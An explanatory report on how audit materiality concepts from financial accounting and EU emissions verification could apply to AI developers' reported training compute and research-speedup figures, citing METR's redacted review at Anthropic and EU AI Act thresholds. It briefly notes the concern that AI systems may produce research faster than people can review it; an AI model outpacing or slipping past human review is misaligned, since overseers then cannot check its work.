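# Materiality Thresholds for Reported AI Compute and Research Speedup: Lessons from Financial Audits and Emissions Verification

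## What is materiality, and why would a regulator need it for AI figures?

In auditing, an error in a report is material if it could change a decision of someone who reasonably relies on that report. Accountants apply this concept to company accounts, and verifiers in the European Union apply it to the greenhouse gas emissions that factories and airlines report. An auditor who approves a set of accounts states that they contain no material error, not that every figure is exact, so someone has to decide how large an error must be to count as material.

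AI developers have begun to report two figures that governments might act on: the amount of computation used to train a model, and how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. Neither figure can be exact, so the question is how large an error in each should count as material, and how far the practices of financial auditors and emissions verifiers help to answer it. As of December 2026, no law, standard or published proposal appears to set such a threshold for either figure.

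### Why no check can promise an exact figure

Suppose a rowing club holds a summer fair, and the treasurer reports takings of 4,120 euros. A member who handled none of the money checks the figure by counting the cash box, adding up the slips from each stall and asking about the one stall whose takings look low. None of this can recover a sale that nobody wrote down. More hours of checking would turn up more errors, but each would take longer to find, and the checker would never be certain that the figure was exact. So the checker concludes only that the figure is not wrong by an amount the members would care about, which is what the club needs to know.

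That amount depends on what the members want to do. If they want to buy a 4,000-euro boat, an overstatement of 150 euros matters because the club has only 3,970 euros and can't afford it. If the boat costs 2,500 euros, the same error doesn't affect whether they can buy it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), which governs checks on emissions reports, defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data. The definition excludes permitted uncertainty, meaning measurement imprecision that the rules accept in advance. Similarly, if the rowing club let each stall round its takings to the nearest euro, the total would be slightly wrong, but the rounding would not count as a misstatement.

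Under the EU regulation, a misstatement is material if it exceeds the materiality level, alone or combined with others, or if it is smaller but could still affect how the authority treats the report. The materiality level is usually a percentage of a larger quantity called the benchmark. For a profit-making company, the benchmark is often pre-tax profit, and 5 percent is a common starting point. For emissions, the benchmark is the reported total, and the level is 2 or 5 percent.

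Choosing the benchmark takes judgement. *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), the materiality standard from the international auditing board IAASB, lists factors to consider, including which items users tend to look at and how much a possible benchmark varies from year to year. A volatile benchmark is a poor choice because the same error would be material in a bad year and trivial in a good one.

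Materiality concerns the size and nature of an error, while assurance is the auditors' term for how confident the checker is that no such error remains. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the checker states positively that the report is free from material misstatement. Limited assurance is lower, and the checker states only that nothing came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. Materiality and assurance can be set independently. The rowing club's checker could be very confident that the takings contain no error above 500 euros, or only fairly confident that they contain none above 50. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, sets out a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for how confident an auditor is in the conclusions. When the audit covers a number, such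 a scale also needs a materiality level, because "confident that the figure is right" has no definite meaning until someone has decided how large an error is acceptable.

### Reporter, checker and user

In any such arrangement, a reporter produces the figure, a checker examines it, and a user decides something with it. At the club, these are the treasurer, the member with the cash box, and the members who vote on the boat. In the EU's emissions system, they are the plant operator, an accredited verifier, and the public authority that receives the report. The EU regulation requires the verifier to be independent of both the operator and the authority, and to work with professional scepticism, which means expecting that the report may contain material misstatements.

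Materiality depends on what matters to the users of a report, not to the reporter or the checker. For company accounts, the IAASB ties it to the economic decisions users make based on the accounts. Auditors consider users as a group, setting aside the special needs of any one of them, and may assume that users know something of business, read diligently and understand that estimates are uncertain. American law applies a similar test based on investors. The *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, notes that the Supreme Court asks whether a reasonable investor would probably have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

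An auditor has to guess what a company's many shareholders have in common, whereas a regulator is a single user whose decisions the law has often written down in advance. The IAASB's guidance on public bodies, whose accounts go mainly to legislators and regulators, covers a similar case. Decisions based on those accounts may not be economic, and law and the information needs of legislators and the public influence what counts as material. This is probably a closer model for AI figures than the ordinary company audit.

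The three roles already exist in AI in rough form. Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for such work and that most such information had previously come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public material and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used that right on a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

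Readers of company accounts can interpret an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers, because public standards define "free from material misstatement" and how the auditor must reach that conclusion. No comparable standard exists for claims about research speed, so readers of METR's conclusion have to take both the hidden evidence and the unstated tolerance for error on trust.

### The two figures

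Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines perform to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It is close to a physical quantity, because the chips either performed an operation or did not. The two usual methods are to count from the hardware or to calculate from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The design method, for most large language models, gives approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model processed in training. The European Commission's (2025) guidance for developers under the EU's AI Act gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion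 parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

A quantity that is close to physical still leaves room for disagreement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, notes that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2 for the same model. Someone also has to decide which operations to count. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission wants the computation for all 100 included, provided the data are not publicly accessible. It does not require developers to count failed experiments that only taught the staff something. A developer who leaves out the 90 discarded examples has broken a rule, and a checker with access to the records can in principle find the error.

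Research speedup is harder to measure. It is how many times faster AI research goes with AI assistance than without it, so 1 means no effect and 2 means research takes half the time. Measuring it requires comparing the actual pace of research with the pace at the same company over the same months if its researchers had worked without AI. Nobody can observe that second pace, so every figure for research speedup is an estimate that depends on how somebody estimated it.

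In its work at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). A doubled pace does not by itself establish a research speedup of 2, because other things may also have changed. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On one simple reading, progress without AI would then have run at 1.2 times the old pace, and the speedup from AI would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. A different but equally defensible share would give a different speedup from the same data.

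Surveying staff does not solve the problem. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an employee survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. Earlier METR research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

### What a regulator might decide with them

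Regulators use compute figures mainly to decide whether a legal duty applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how lawmakers use training compute to identify potentially dangerous models and attach requirements to them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties cost money, and Erben and colleagues list under-reporting compute to escape them as one of two main worries about compliance. The other is that developers will not declare some training runs at all.

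The decisions that might depend on research speedup are less settled, because no comparable legal duty is tied to it yet. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a set of metrics, gives several examples. Policymakers may have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to adjust regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. A major concern of the paper is that oversight will fall short of what the work needs if AI systems produce experiments and code faster than people can review them.

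How much error a regulator can tolerate in the same figure depends on the decision it has to make. A regulator who wants to know whether AI is accelerating research at all has to distinguish a speedup of 1.1 from a speedup of 1, which means no acceleration. A regulator deciding whether a company's review staff can cope with research at double speed could probably accept an error of 0.2 in either direction.

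### A compute threshold is not a materiality level

Compute thresholds and materiality levels are easy to confuse because both are numerical limits that come up in the same discussions. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, expressed in FLOP, at which a legal duty begins. A materiality level is a limit on the error in a reported quantity, usually expressed as a percentage. In the rowing club example, the threshold corresponds to the price of the boat, and the materiality level is the size of mistake in the takings that the members would tolerate. Lawmakers can change one without changing the other. For example, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would change which developers have duties but not how accurately anyone must report.

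A materiality level and a regulatory threshold interact when a reported figure is close to the threshold. Suppose the materiality level is 5 percent. One developer reports 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but the true total is 4.5 percent higher. The error is below the materiality level, yet the true total is 1.003 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the duties apply. Another developer reports 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is wrong by 10 percent. That error is twice the materiality level, but the model is far above the threshold whether the figure is too high or too low. A percentage test alone would pass the first report and fail the second, the opposite of what a regulator needs if it only wants to know who has duties. The EU's emissions rules also treat an error as material if it could affect how the authority treats the report, and that test would catch the first case.

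Something similar has happened with research speedup, under a threshold that a company set for itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where automation by AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of the report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That figure is only 1.5 percent below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, yet the public statement that the speedup was less than twofold depended on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks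 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The nearest things to a rule

A few published numbers resemble a materiality level for compute but were meant for other purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* accepting any approximations that together change total compute by less than 5 percent, such as leaving minor parts of the model out of the formula. This recommendation has no legal force. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator should suspect non-compliance when a developer's two estimates of the same training run differ by more than a factor of 10. This is a very loose threshold for triggering an investigation.

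The only official error margin for reported training compute comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidance. Developers may estimate compute by any method, so long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. This margin sets how precise the estimate must be, and it exists partly because developers must sometimes estimate before training has finished. It does not define which errors would make a report unfit to rely on, which is what a checker needs to know. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith and stay within the margin, even if the model's true total were 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold.

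## How do financial auditors turn materiality into a number?

An auditor needs a materiality level before the work starts, because it determines how many invoices to test and which subsidiaries to examine. The auditor picks a benchmark, takes a percentage of it, and sets two smaller amounts to use during the work. At the end, the auditor adds up the errors the company has not corrected and compares the total with the materiality level.

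Many countries follow the IAASB's ISA 320 for setting the number and ISA 450 for evaluating errors. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, issues British versions derived from the international standards, according to *ISA 320*, a guide from the accountants' institute ICAEW. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow AS 2105, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. The steps are nearly the same in both systems.

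### The benchmark and the percentage

Suppose a manufacturer has a pre-tax profit of 200 million euros and revenue of 4 billion. Its shareholders mostly look at profit, so the auditor uses pre-tax profit as the benchmark and applies 5 percent, which gives a materiality level of 10 million euros.

The 5 percent figure is widely used, but neither the UK standard nor the PCAOB requires it. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) gives it as an example of what an auditor might consider appropriate for a profit-making manufacturer. The standard's only other example is 1 percent of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, and it adds that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. The PCAOB gives no percentages. It requires auditors to consider the company's earnings and other relevant factors, and to express the materiality level as a specified amount.

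The other customary percentages come from audit firms' internal manuals. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2013) compared the manuals of six firms, and its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) compared those of eight. The table gives the ranges for "public interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Some firms allow higher percentages for other clients.

| Quantity | Example in ISA 320 | Range in firms' manuals | Review |
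|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax profit | 5% | up to 10%, mostly starting at 3% or 5% | FRC, 2017 |
| Revenue or expenses | 1% | 0.25% to 5%, mostly 0.5% to 2% | FRC, 2017 |
| Net assets or equity | none | up to 5% | FRC, 2017 |
| Total assets | none | up to 3% | FRC, 2013 |
| Gross profit | none | up to 10% | FRC, 2013 |

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of percentage. For the same manufacturer, 1 percent of revenue is 40 million, which is a fifth of its profit and four times the 10 million threshold based on profit. The two customary percentages, 5 percent of profit and 1 percent of revenue, give the same threshold only when profit is 20 percent of revenue, and this manufacturer's profit is only 5 percent of revenue. To get 10 million from revenue, its auditor would have to use 0.25 percent, the lowest figure in any of the eight manuals.

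An auditor would find it hard to justify the revenue benchmark here, because the FRC expects pre-tax profit to be the main benchmark for most listed trading companies. But auditors do not always explain their choice. In 2013 the FRC examined 26 audits. In over a third of them, the auditor used a benchmark that the company's directors had not named as a key measure, and recorded no reason for this in the audit file.

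### Two smaller amounts

If the auditor designed tests to catch only errors above 10 million, several smaller errors could go undetected and add up to more than that. The auditor therefore works to a lower figure, called "performance materiality" in the international standards and "tolerable misstatement" in the American ones. At 75 percent of materiality, this lower figure is 7.5 million for the manufacturer.

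Neither system prescribes the 75 percent. The FRC defines the purpose of the reduction as lowering "aggregation risk", the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed the materiality level. It leaves the amount to the auditor's judgement, which should account for the errors found in earlier years. Most of the manuals in the 2017 review allow a figure between 40 and 80 percent. Auditors call the reduction a "haircut" and make it larger when a company's internal controls are weak. Three of the eight firms also recommend a larger haircut in the first year with a new client, when the auditor knows the business least. At 50 percent, the manufacturer's auditor would use a threshold of 5 million and have to test more.

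In 2013 the FRC found little sign of this judgement. At three of the six firms, every audit it examined used the highest percentage the manual allowed. One team raised performance materiality from 50 to 75 percent of materiality, partly to offset a fall in materiality itself. That defeats the purpose of the gap between the two, which should depend on how many errors the auditor expects to miss.

The second amount is a floor below which errors are "clearly trivial" and the auditor need not record them. All eight firms in the 2017 review set it at no more than 5 percent of the materiality level, which would be at most 0.5 million for the manufacturer. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) states that "clearly trivial" is not the same as "not material". Trivial errors must be of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than material ones and remain inconsequential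 when added together. If there is any doubt, the auditor records the error.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose the auditor finds three errors that overstate the manufacturer's profit, by 4, 3 and 5 million. ISA 450 distinguishes three kinds of error, and these are one of each.

The 3 million is a factual misstatement, meaning one that is not in doubt. The company recorded a January sale in December. The 4 million is a projected misstatement. The auditor tested 50 million of the 400 million in invoices and found that the tested invoices were overstated by 0.5 million, or 1 percent. At that rate, all the invoices together are overstated by 4 million, and the auditor counts the full amount despite having found only 0.5 million of it.

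The 5 million is a judgemental misstatement. The company expects customers to leave 20 million of their bills unpaid, while the evidence supports any figure from 25 to 32 million. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the misstatement is the difference between the company's estimate and the nearest reasonable one, which is 5 million. If the company had chosen 25 million, there would ordinarily be no misstatement, even if the auditor thought 28 million was more likely. A company could exploit this by choosing the most flattering reasonable figure for every estimate, so the standard also requires auditors to check whether individually reasonable estimates are all skewed in the same direction.

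Each of the three errors is below the performance materiality of 7.5 million, but together they come to 12 million, which is above the materiality level of 10 million. The accounts are therefore materially misstated unless the company corrects some of the errors. The auditor asks it to correct all three. If it corrects only the 5 million error, the remaining 7 million is below the materiality level but leaves room for only 3 million in errors that the auditor has missed. When uncorrected errors come close to the materiality level, the PCAOB expects the auditor to do more testing or make sure that the company corrects enough to reduce the risk of a material misstatement.

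With the revenue benchmark, none of this would happen, because the 12 million would be less than a third of the 40 million materiality level. Performance materiality would be 30 million and the trivial floor 2 million, so the auditor would also test fewer invoices and might miss the error in them. A higher materiality level reduces both the number of errors the auditor finds and the number the company has to correct.

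Errors in opposite directions do not always cancel out. Under ISA 450, a material overstatement of revenue makes the accounts materially misstated even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged. An auditor may offset small errors within the same account, but must first consider whether the tests missed others in that account.

Before making the final comparison, the auditor checks whether the materiality level still fits the company's actual results. If the 10 million was 5 percent of forecast profit and actual profit is only 120 million, the level should fall to 6 million, which makes the remaining 7 million of errors material. In three of the 26 audits in its 2013 review, the FRC found that results had fallen short of the forecast and saw no evidence that the auditors had considered lowering the level. In two others, the auditors noticed the shortfall but did not ask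 whether the work already done was still sufficient.

A numerically small error can still be material under SAB 99, guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so even a correct comparison is not conclusive.

### When profit is close to zero

Suppose the manufacturer's profit falls to 2 million euros while its revenue stays at 4 billion. Five percent of profit is now 100,000 euros, or 0.0025 percent of revenue. Auditing a business of that size to that precision would be extremely expensive, and shareholders probably do not need it. They own the same factories as the year before, and an error of 200,000 euros would hardly change their estimate of what those factories are worth.

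The calculation gives an even stranger result when the company makes a loss. If the auditor ignored the minus sign, a loss of 400 million would give a materiality level of 20 million, twice the level for the year in which the company earned 200 million.

ISA 320 allows alternatives when reported profit is a poor benchmark. If something exceptional has depressed profit, the auditor can use a "normalised" figure based on past results. If profit is volatile, gross profit or revenue may be a better benchmark. In an owner-managed business where the owner takes most of the profit as salary, the auditor can use profit before that salary.

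The FRC reported in 2017 that some auditors averaged profit over several years, especially for mining and oil companies, whose profits swing with commodity prices. If the manufacturer earned 220, 180 and 2 million in three successive years, the average is 134 million, and 5 percent of that is 6.7 million. Three of the eight firms allowed auditors to use forecasts of future profit. Forecasts are harder to defend, because the auditor has to explain why next year's expected profit should determine how large an error is acceptable in this year's accounts. The firms' manuals typically gave little or no guidance for companies making a loss.

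These methods leave a lot of discretion, and auditors and companies have sometimes used it badly. In its 2013 review, the FRC found auditors increasing the profit benchmark by adding back the write-down of brands and goodwill, a cost that recurs every year. In one audit, they added back a subsidiary's losses. Neither looked like the kind of exceptional item the standard describes.

The American evidence comes from companies' managers, who judge whether past errors were material, subject to their auditors' approval. The SEC sometimes writes to a company to ask why it treated an error as immaterial, and later publishes the correspondence. Acito, Burks and Johnson's *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (2019) examines 108 of these exchanges, about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. Managers often argued that an error looked large only because earnings in that period were abnormally low.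 The researchers compared those earnings with the same company's earnings in other periods and found 17 to 26 percent of the claims suspect. The SEC had not challenged any of them.

### The levels auditors actually use

Since 2012, auditors of many listed British companies have had to disclose how they applied materiality, which makes it possible to compare them. The FRC reviewed the 2015 to 2017 audit reports of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock exchange. Each year, most auditors used a profit-based benchmark, and the most common percentage was 5. One of the four largest firms used less than 5 percent in about half of its profit-based audits, although the FRC had identified it as the most aggressive firm four years earlier.

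Auditors apply the 5 percent to different versions of profit, so their materiality levels are less consistent than they appear. More of the FTSE 350 audits used an adjusted or normalised profit than used the profit in the accounts. If the manufacturer's auditor added back 60 million of restructuring costs, the benchmark would rise from 200 to 260 million and the materiality level from 10 to 13 million. The auditor could still call this 5 percent, although it is 6.5 percent of the reported profit. Hallman and colleagues (2017), cited by Acito and colleagues, studied British audit reports and found that in about half of the audits sampled, the auditors raised the benchmark by adding back special or non-cash items. In the United States, Choudhary and colleagues (2017) found in PCAOB inspection data that materiality levels varied considerably around 5 percent of pre-tax earnings, mainly because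 auditors had adjusted the earnings or used another benchmark.

To see how far firms could differ on the same facts, the FRC applied the eight manuals to an imaginary company with a pre-tax profit of £100 million and net assets of £500 million. With profit as the benchmark, £5 million was the highest materiality level that three of the firms allowed and the lowest that four others allowed. With net assets, the level could be anything from £1 million to £25 million. In a similar exercise in 2013, a single firm's manual permitted any level from £15 million to £200 million, depending on the benchmark and percentage, for a retailer with revenue of £5 billion, gross profit of £2 billion and pre-tax profit of £500 million.

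These calculations show what the manuals permit, and auditors do not choose at random within the ranges. But the 2013 review found that the ranges also made a difference in real audits. Teams at firms with wide ranges generally set higher materiality levels, even though they tended to avoid the top of the range while teams at some firms with narrow ranges used the maximum. At one firm, no team used the maximum, but most chose a percentage above anything the stricter firms allowed.

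Errors well above 5 percent can also be judged immaterial after they are discovered. In half of the cases that Acito and colleagues studied, the error had misstated earnings by at least 23.7 percent in one or more periods. At Sara Lee, a food company, the errors exceeded 5 percent of net income in several reporting periods. The company sent the SEC a 13-page analysis arguing that the errors would not have influenced a reasonable person, and the SEC asked no further questions. The SEC explicitly disputed the numerical part of the company's argument in only 6.4 percent of all 108 cases.

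Low or break-even earnings explain about half of the periods in which an error exceeded 5 percent, but the other half is harder to explain. The sample is not typical, because the SEC asked about only 4 percent of the errors that companies had corrected as immaterial and tended to pick the larger and more complicated ones. The cases are therefore weak evidence of the materiality levels auditors use to plan their work. They do show that companies, auditors and the SEC have not treated 5 percent as the point at which an error becomes material.

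### Whether the percentages mean anything

Neither the standards nor the FRC's reviews derive 5 percent of profit, or any other percentage, from evidence about what would change the decisions of people who use the accounts. The history of the firms' manuals suggests that other factors have influenced the figures. In 2013 the FRC found that five of the six largest firms had changed their guidance within two years, mostly in ways that allowed higher materiality levels or smaller samples. Audit fees were under pressure at the time. One firm more than tripled its maximum percentage for one benchmark in an initiative that seemed to be mainly about efficiency. The FRC remarked that, if materiality reflects users' needs, the firms must have believed those needs had changed. After the review, four of the six firms lowered their percentages for profit. Investors are unlikely to have become more tolerant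 of error and then less tolerant within about six years.

The case for customary percentages is that an auditor needs a starting number and cannot ask thousands of shareholders how large an error would change their minds. A customary figure also makes an unusual choice easier to notice. The FRC interviewed 36 chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's audit. Some took comfort from a "standard" 5 percent, and four had judged their auditor's level against competitors' levels. One committee thought the level was too high and persuaded the auditor to lower it for a higher fee. The FRC does not support a blanket 5 percent, but it considers an explanation particularly important when an auditor goes above that figure.

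This is a good argument for having a customary percentage, but it supports 4 or 6 percent equally well. Auditors find 5 percent useful because other auditors use it and readers of accounts expect it, and there is no such custom yet for reports on training compute or research speedup. A regulator of AI developers could still adopt the procedure of setting an amount in advance, working to a lower one and adding up the errors, and it could base the amount on the decision it has to make.

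## When is a small error material in a financial audit?

Even if the uncorrected errors add up to less than the materiality level, an auditor must consider what kind of errors they are. A small error can matter because of what it hides or changes, which auditors call qualitative materiality. In the United States, the idea rests on two Supreme Court decisions and on guidance that the SEC's staff issued in 1999, when many companies treated 5 percent as a safe limit.

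### The legal test

The first case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), arose from a takeover. National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries, and TSC's board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares at a fixed price). TSC's shareholders approved the deal after receiving a statement that recommended it. Northway, one of those shareholders, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board.

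A lower court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this test was too easy to meet, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it need not be important enough to change the vote.

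On this test, the same fact can be material in one report and immaterial in another, depending on what else the report discloses. TSC's shareholders already knew that National had influence, because the statement said it owned 34 percent of the company and had nominated five of its ten directors. The Court therefore did not consider the missing fact about the chairman obviously material. If the statement had also left out the stake and the nominations, the Court said, it would have been materially misleading. The Court left for trial whether it mattered that shareholders might have calculated a gain of 22 percent on their ordinary shares when the companies' own figures implied 14 percent.

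The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al.* (1988), dealt with events that may never happen. Basic began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in 1976. It publicly denied any negotiations three times before accepting an offer in December 1978. Investors who had sold their shares after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides have agreed on the price and structure of the deal.

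The Court rejected that rule and applied the test from the TSC case. It held that the materiality of a possible merger depends on how probable the merger is and how significant it would be for the company. NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, describes this as probability multiplied by magnitude. For example, a 20 percent chance of a merger that would raise the share price by half is worth 10 percent of the share price to an investor. A new contract that is certain to raise the price by 1 percent is worth much less, even though the merger will probably never happen. In an audit, this weighing is mainly useful for figures that depend on future events, such as the cost of a lawsuit, because a confirmed error has a probability of 1.

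The Court agreed that Basic's rule would be easier to follow, but said that any rule that made a single fact decisive would cover too much or too little. It took the same view of statistical significance in 2011. According to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*, investors accused Matrixx, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam, of not disclosing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that such reports could matter to investors only if they were statistically significant. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* reports that the Court unanimously disagreed.

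Accounting standards use similar definitions. In 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, defined an error as material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. The FASB dropped this wording in 2010 and restored it in 2018. The International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards apply to listed companies in the EU, also revised its definition in 2018. Under that definition, an error is material if it "could reasonably be expected to influence" the decisions of the main users of the accounts. This test seems slightly easier to meet than the American "would", but "reasonably" excludes the remote possibilities that worried the Supreme Court.

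### A 4 percent error

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99, says that no one may assume an error is immaterial from its percentage alone. In the bulletin's example, errors overstate a company's net income by 4 percent, or 2 cents a share. The managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because nothing in the accounts is wrong by more than 5 percent, but the SEC's staff reply that this is not a sufficient reason.

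The staff accept 5 percent as a first step. An auditor may begin by assuming that a smaller error is unlikely to be material, but must then check that assumption against the circumstances. A percentage compares the error only with the company's profit, but under the legal test an investor's view of the error also depends on everything else the investor knows. In 1980, the FASB had refused to set general percentages for much the same reason. Acito and colleagues explain that the SEC also worried that managers were using rules of thumb to hide small errors that could still matter to investors.

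The bulletin lists nine factors that can make a small error material. To see how most of them work, suppose the company has 100 million shares and a true net income of $50 million, or 50 cents a share, but reports $52 million, or 52 cents a share.

If the company earned $51 million the year before, the error makes a fall in profit look like growth. If analysts had forecast 51 cents a share, it also hides that the company missed the forecast. Richard Zabel and James Benjamin of the law firm Akin Gump describe a real dispute of this kind in *Reviewing Materiality in Accounting Fraud* (2002). Citizens Utilities had reported rising revenue and earnings for more than 50 years in a row. Investors alleged that its managers had held back some revenue from 1995 and recorded it in 1996 to continue the streak. A trial judge dismissed the case because the amount was only 1.7 percent of revenue. The appeals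 court let it proceed because the delay had allegedly preserved the trend and helped the company meet analysts' forecasts.

An error of $2 million could matter in several other ways:

- If the company had really lost $1 million, the error would turn the loss into a profit of $1 million.
- If a regulator required it to hold $400 million in capital and it had only $399 million, the error would make it appear to comply, although the capital figure would be wrong by only 0.5 percent. A minimum set in a loan agreement works the same way.
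- If its managers received a bonus for reaching a net income of $51 million, the error would earn them the bonus.

In each of these examples, the true and reported figures fall on opposite sides of a number that somebody acts on, such as a forecast, a legal minimum or a bonus target. The same $2 million error might be harmless if the company had $600 million in capital. The AI developer whose 4.5 percent error kept it just under the EU's compute threshold is in the same position as the company with $399 million.

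Two other factors do not depend on any such number. One is whether the error affects an important part of the business. An error in the results of a new division that brings in only 3 percent of revenue can be material if managers have told investors that the company's future depends on that division. The other is whether the error conceals something illegal. A $50,000 bribe recorded as a consulting fee is only 0.1 percent of this company's net income, but investors would want to know that the company pays bribes. The remaining factor is how precisely anyone can measure the item.

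### Deliberate small errors

If auditors accepted every error below 5 percent, managers could use that margin to distort their reported earnings. The managers of a company that earns $50 million every year could report $47.6 million in the first year, $50 million in the second and $52.4 million in the third. No figure would be wrong by more than 4.8 percent, but earnings would appear to grow by about 5 percent a year when they were actually flat.

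The SEC staff say that intent does not make an error material but can be strong evidence that it is. Managers who deliberately change a figure presumably believe the change will matter to investors. Investors would also want to know if managers were adjusting profits right up to the materiality threshold, because every profit figure the company published would then be less reliable.

A deliberate error can also be illegal even if it is immaterial. A separate part of American securities law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail". Whether an uncorrected error breaks this rule depends on its size, how it arose, how much it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rules are. A company does not have to spend large sums correcting a tiny mistake from a routine process, but senior managers are unlikely to be acting reasonably if they leave a known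 error in place to manage earnings. An auditor who discovers an illegal act must make sure the company's audit committee knows about it, even if it is immaterial, unless it is clearly inconsequential.

American law therefore does not rely on materiality alone to deal with cheating. A regulator could likewise prohibit AI developers from knowingly misstating figures by any amount, and keep the materiality threshold for honest mistakes.

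### Why opposite errors do not simply cancel out

Under both SEC staff guidance and the international auditing standard, auditors should judge each error separately before adding the errors up, so a material overstatement of revenue is still material even if expenses are overstated by the same amount.

The staff also warn against offsetting an exact error with an estimated one. Suppose the company has recorded $3 million of sales in the wrong year, which overstates its profit by exactly $3 million. It has also set aside about $3 million too much for warranty repairs, which understates profit. The repair costs are uncertain, and the true excess could be anywhere from $1 million to $5 million. Together, the two errors could therefore overstate or understate profit by as much as $2 million.

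Small errors can also build up from year to year. If the company overstates its inventory by an extra $1 million every year for six years, each year's profit of $50 million is wrong by only 2 percent. By the sixth year, however, the inventory figure is wrong by $6 million, and correcting it all at once would reduce that year's profit by 12 percent. As Acito and colleagues note, a later SEC bulletin therefore requires companies to measure both an error's effect on the current year and its accumulated total.

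### Figures that nobody can measure exactly

The first factor in SAB 99 is whether the error is in something the company can measure precisely or has to estimate. The SEC staff quote paragraph 130 of the FASB's *Concepts Statement No. 2*, from 1980, which says that a larger deviation may be considered immaterial when less precision is attainable. In the FASB's example, an error that is material in the total of a company's unpaid bills may be trivial in an estimate of what it may have to pay in a lawsuit.

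Suppose a company owes its suppliers $40 million and has an invoice for every dollar. If it reports $39 million, somebody has made a mistake that the auditor can find. Now suppose the company also faces a lawsuit that might cost anywhere from $10 million to $30 million. If it expects to pay $20 million and the auditor would have estimated $21 million, investors learn almost nothing from the difference.

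The extra tolerance depends on how precise a company could have been. A company that guesses the value of its inventory when it could have counted the items should not get extra tolerance for the guess.

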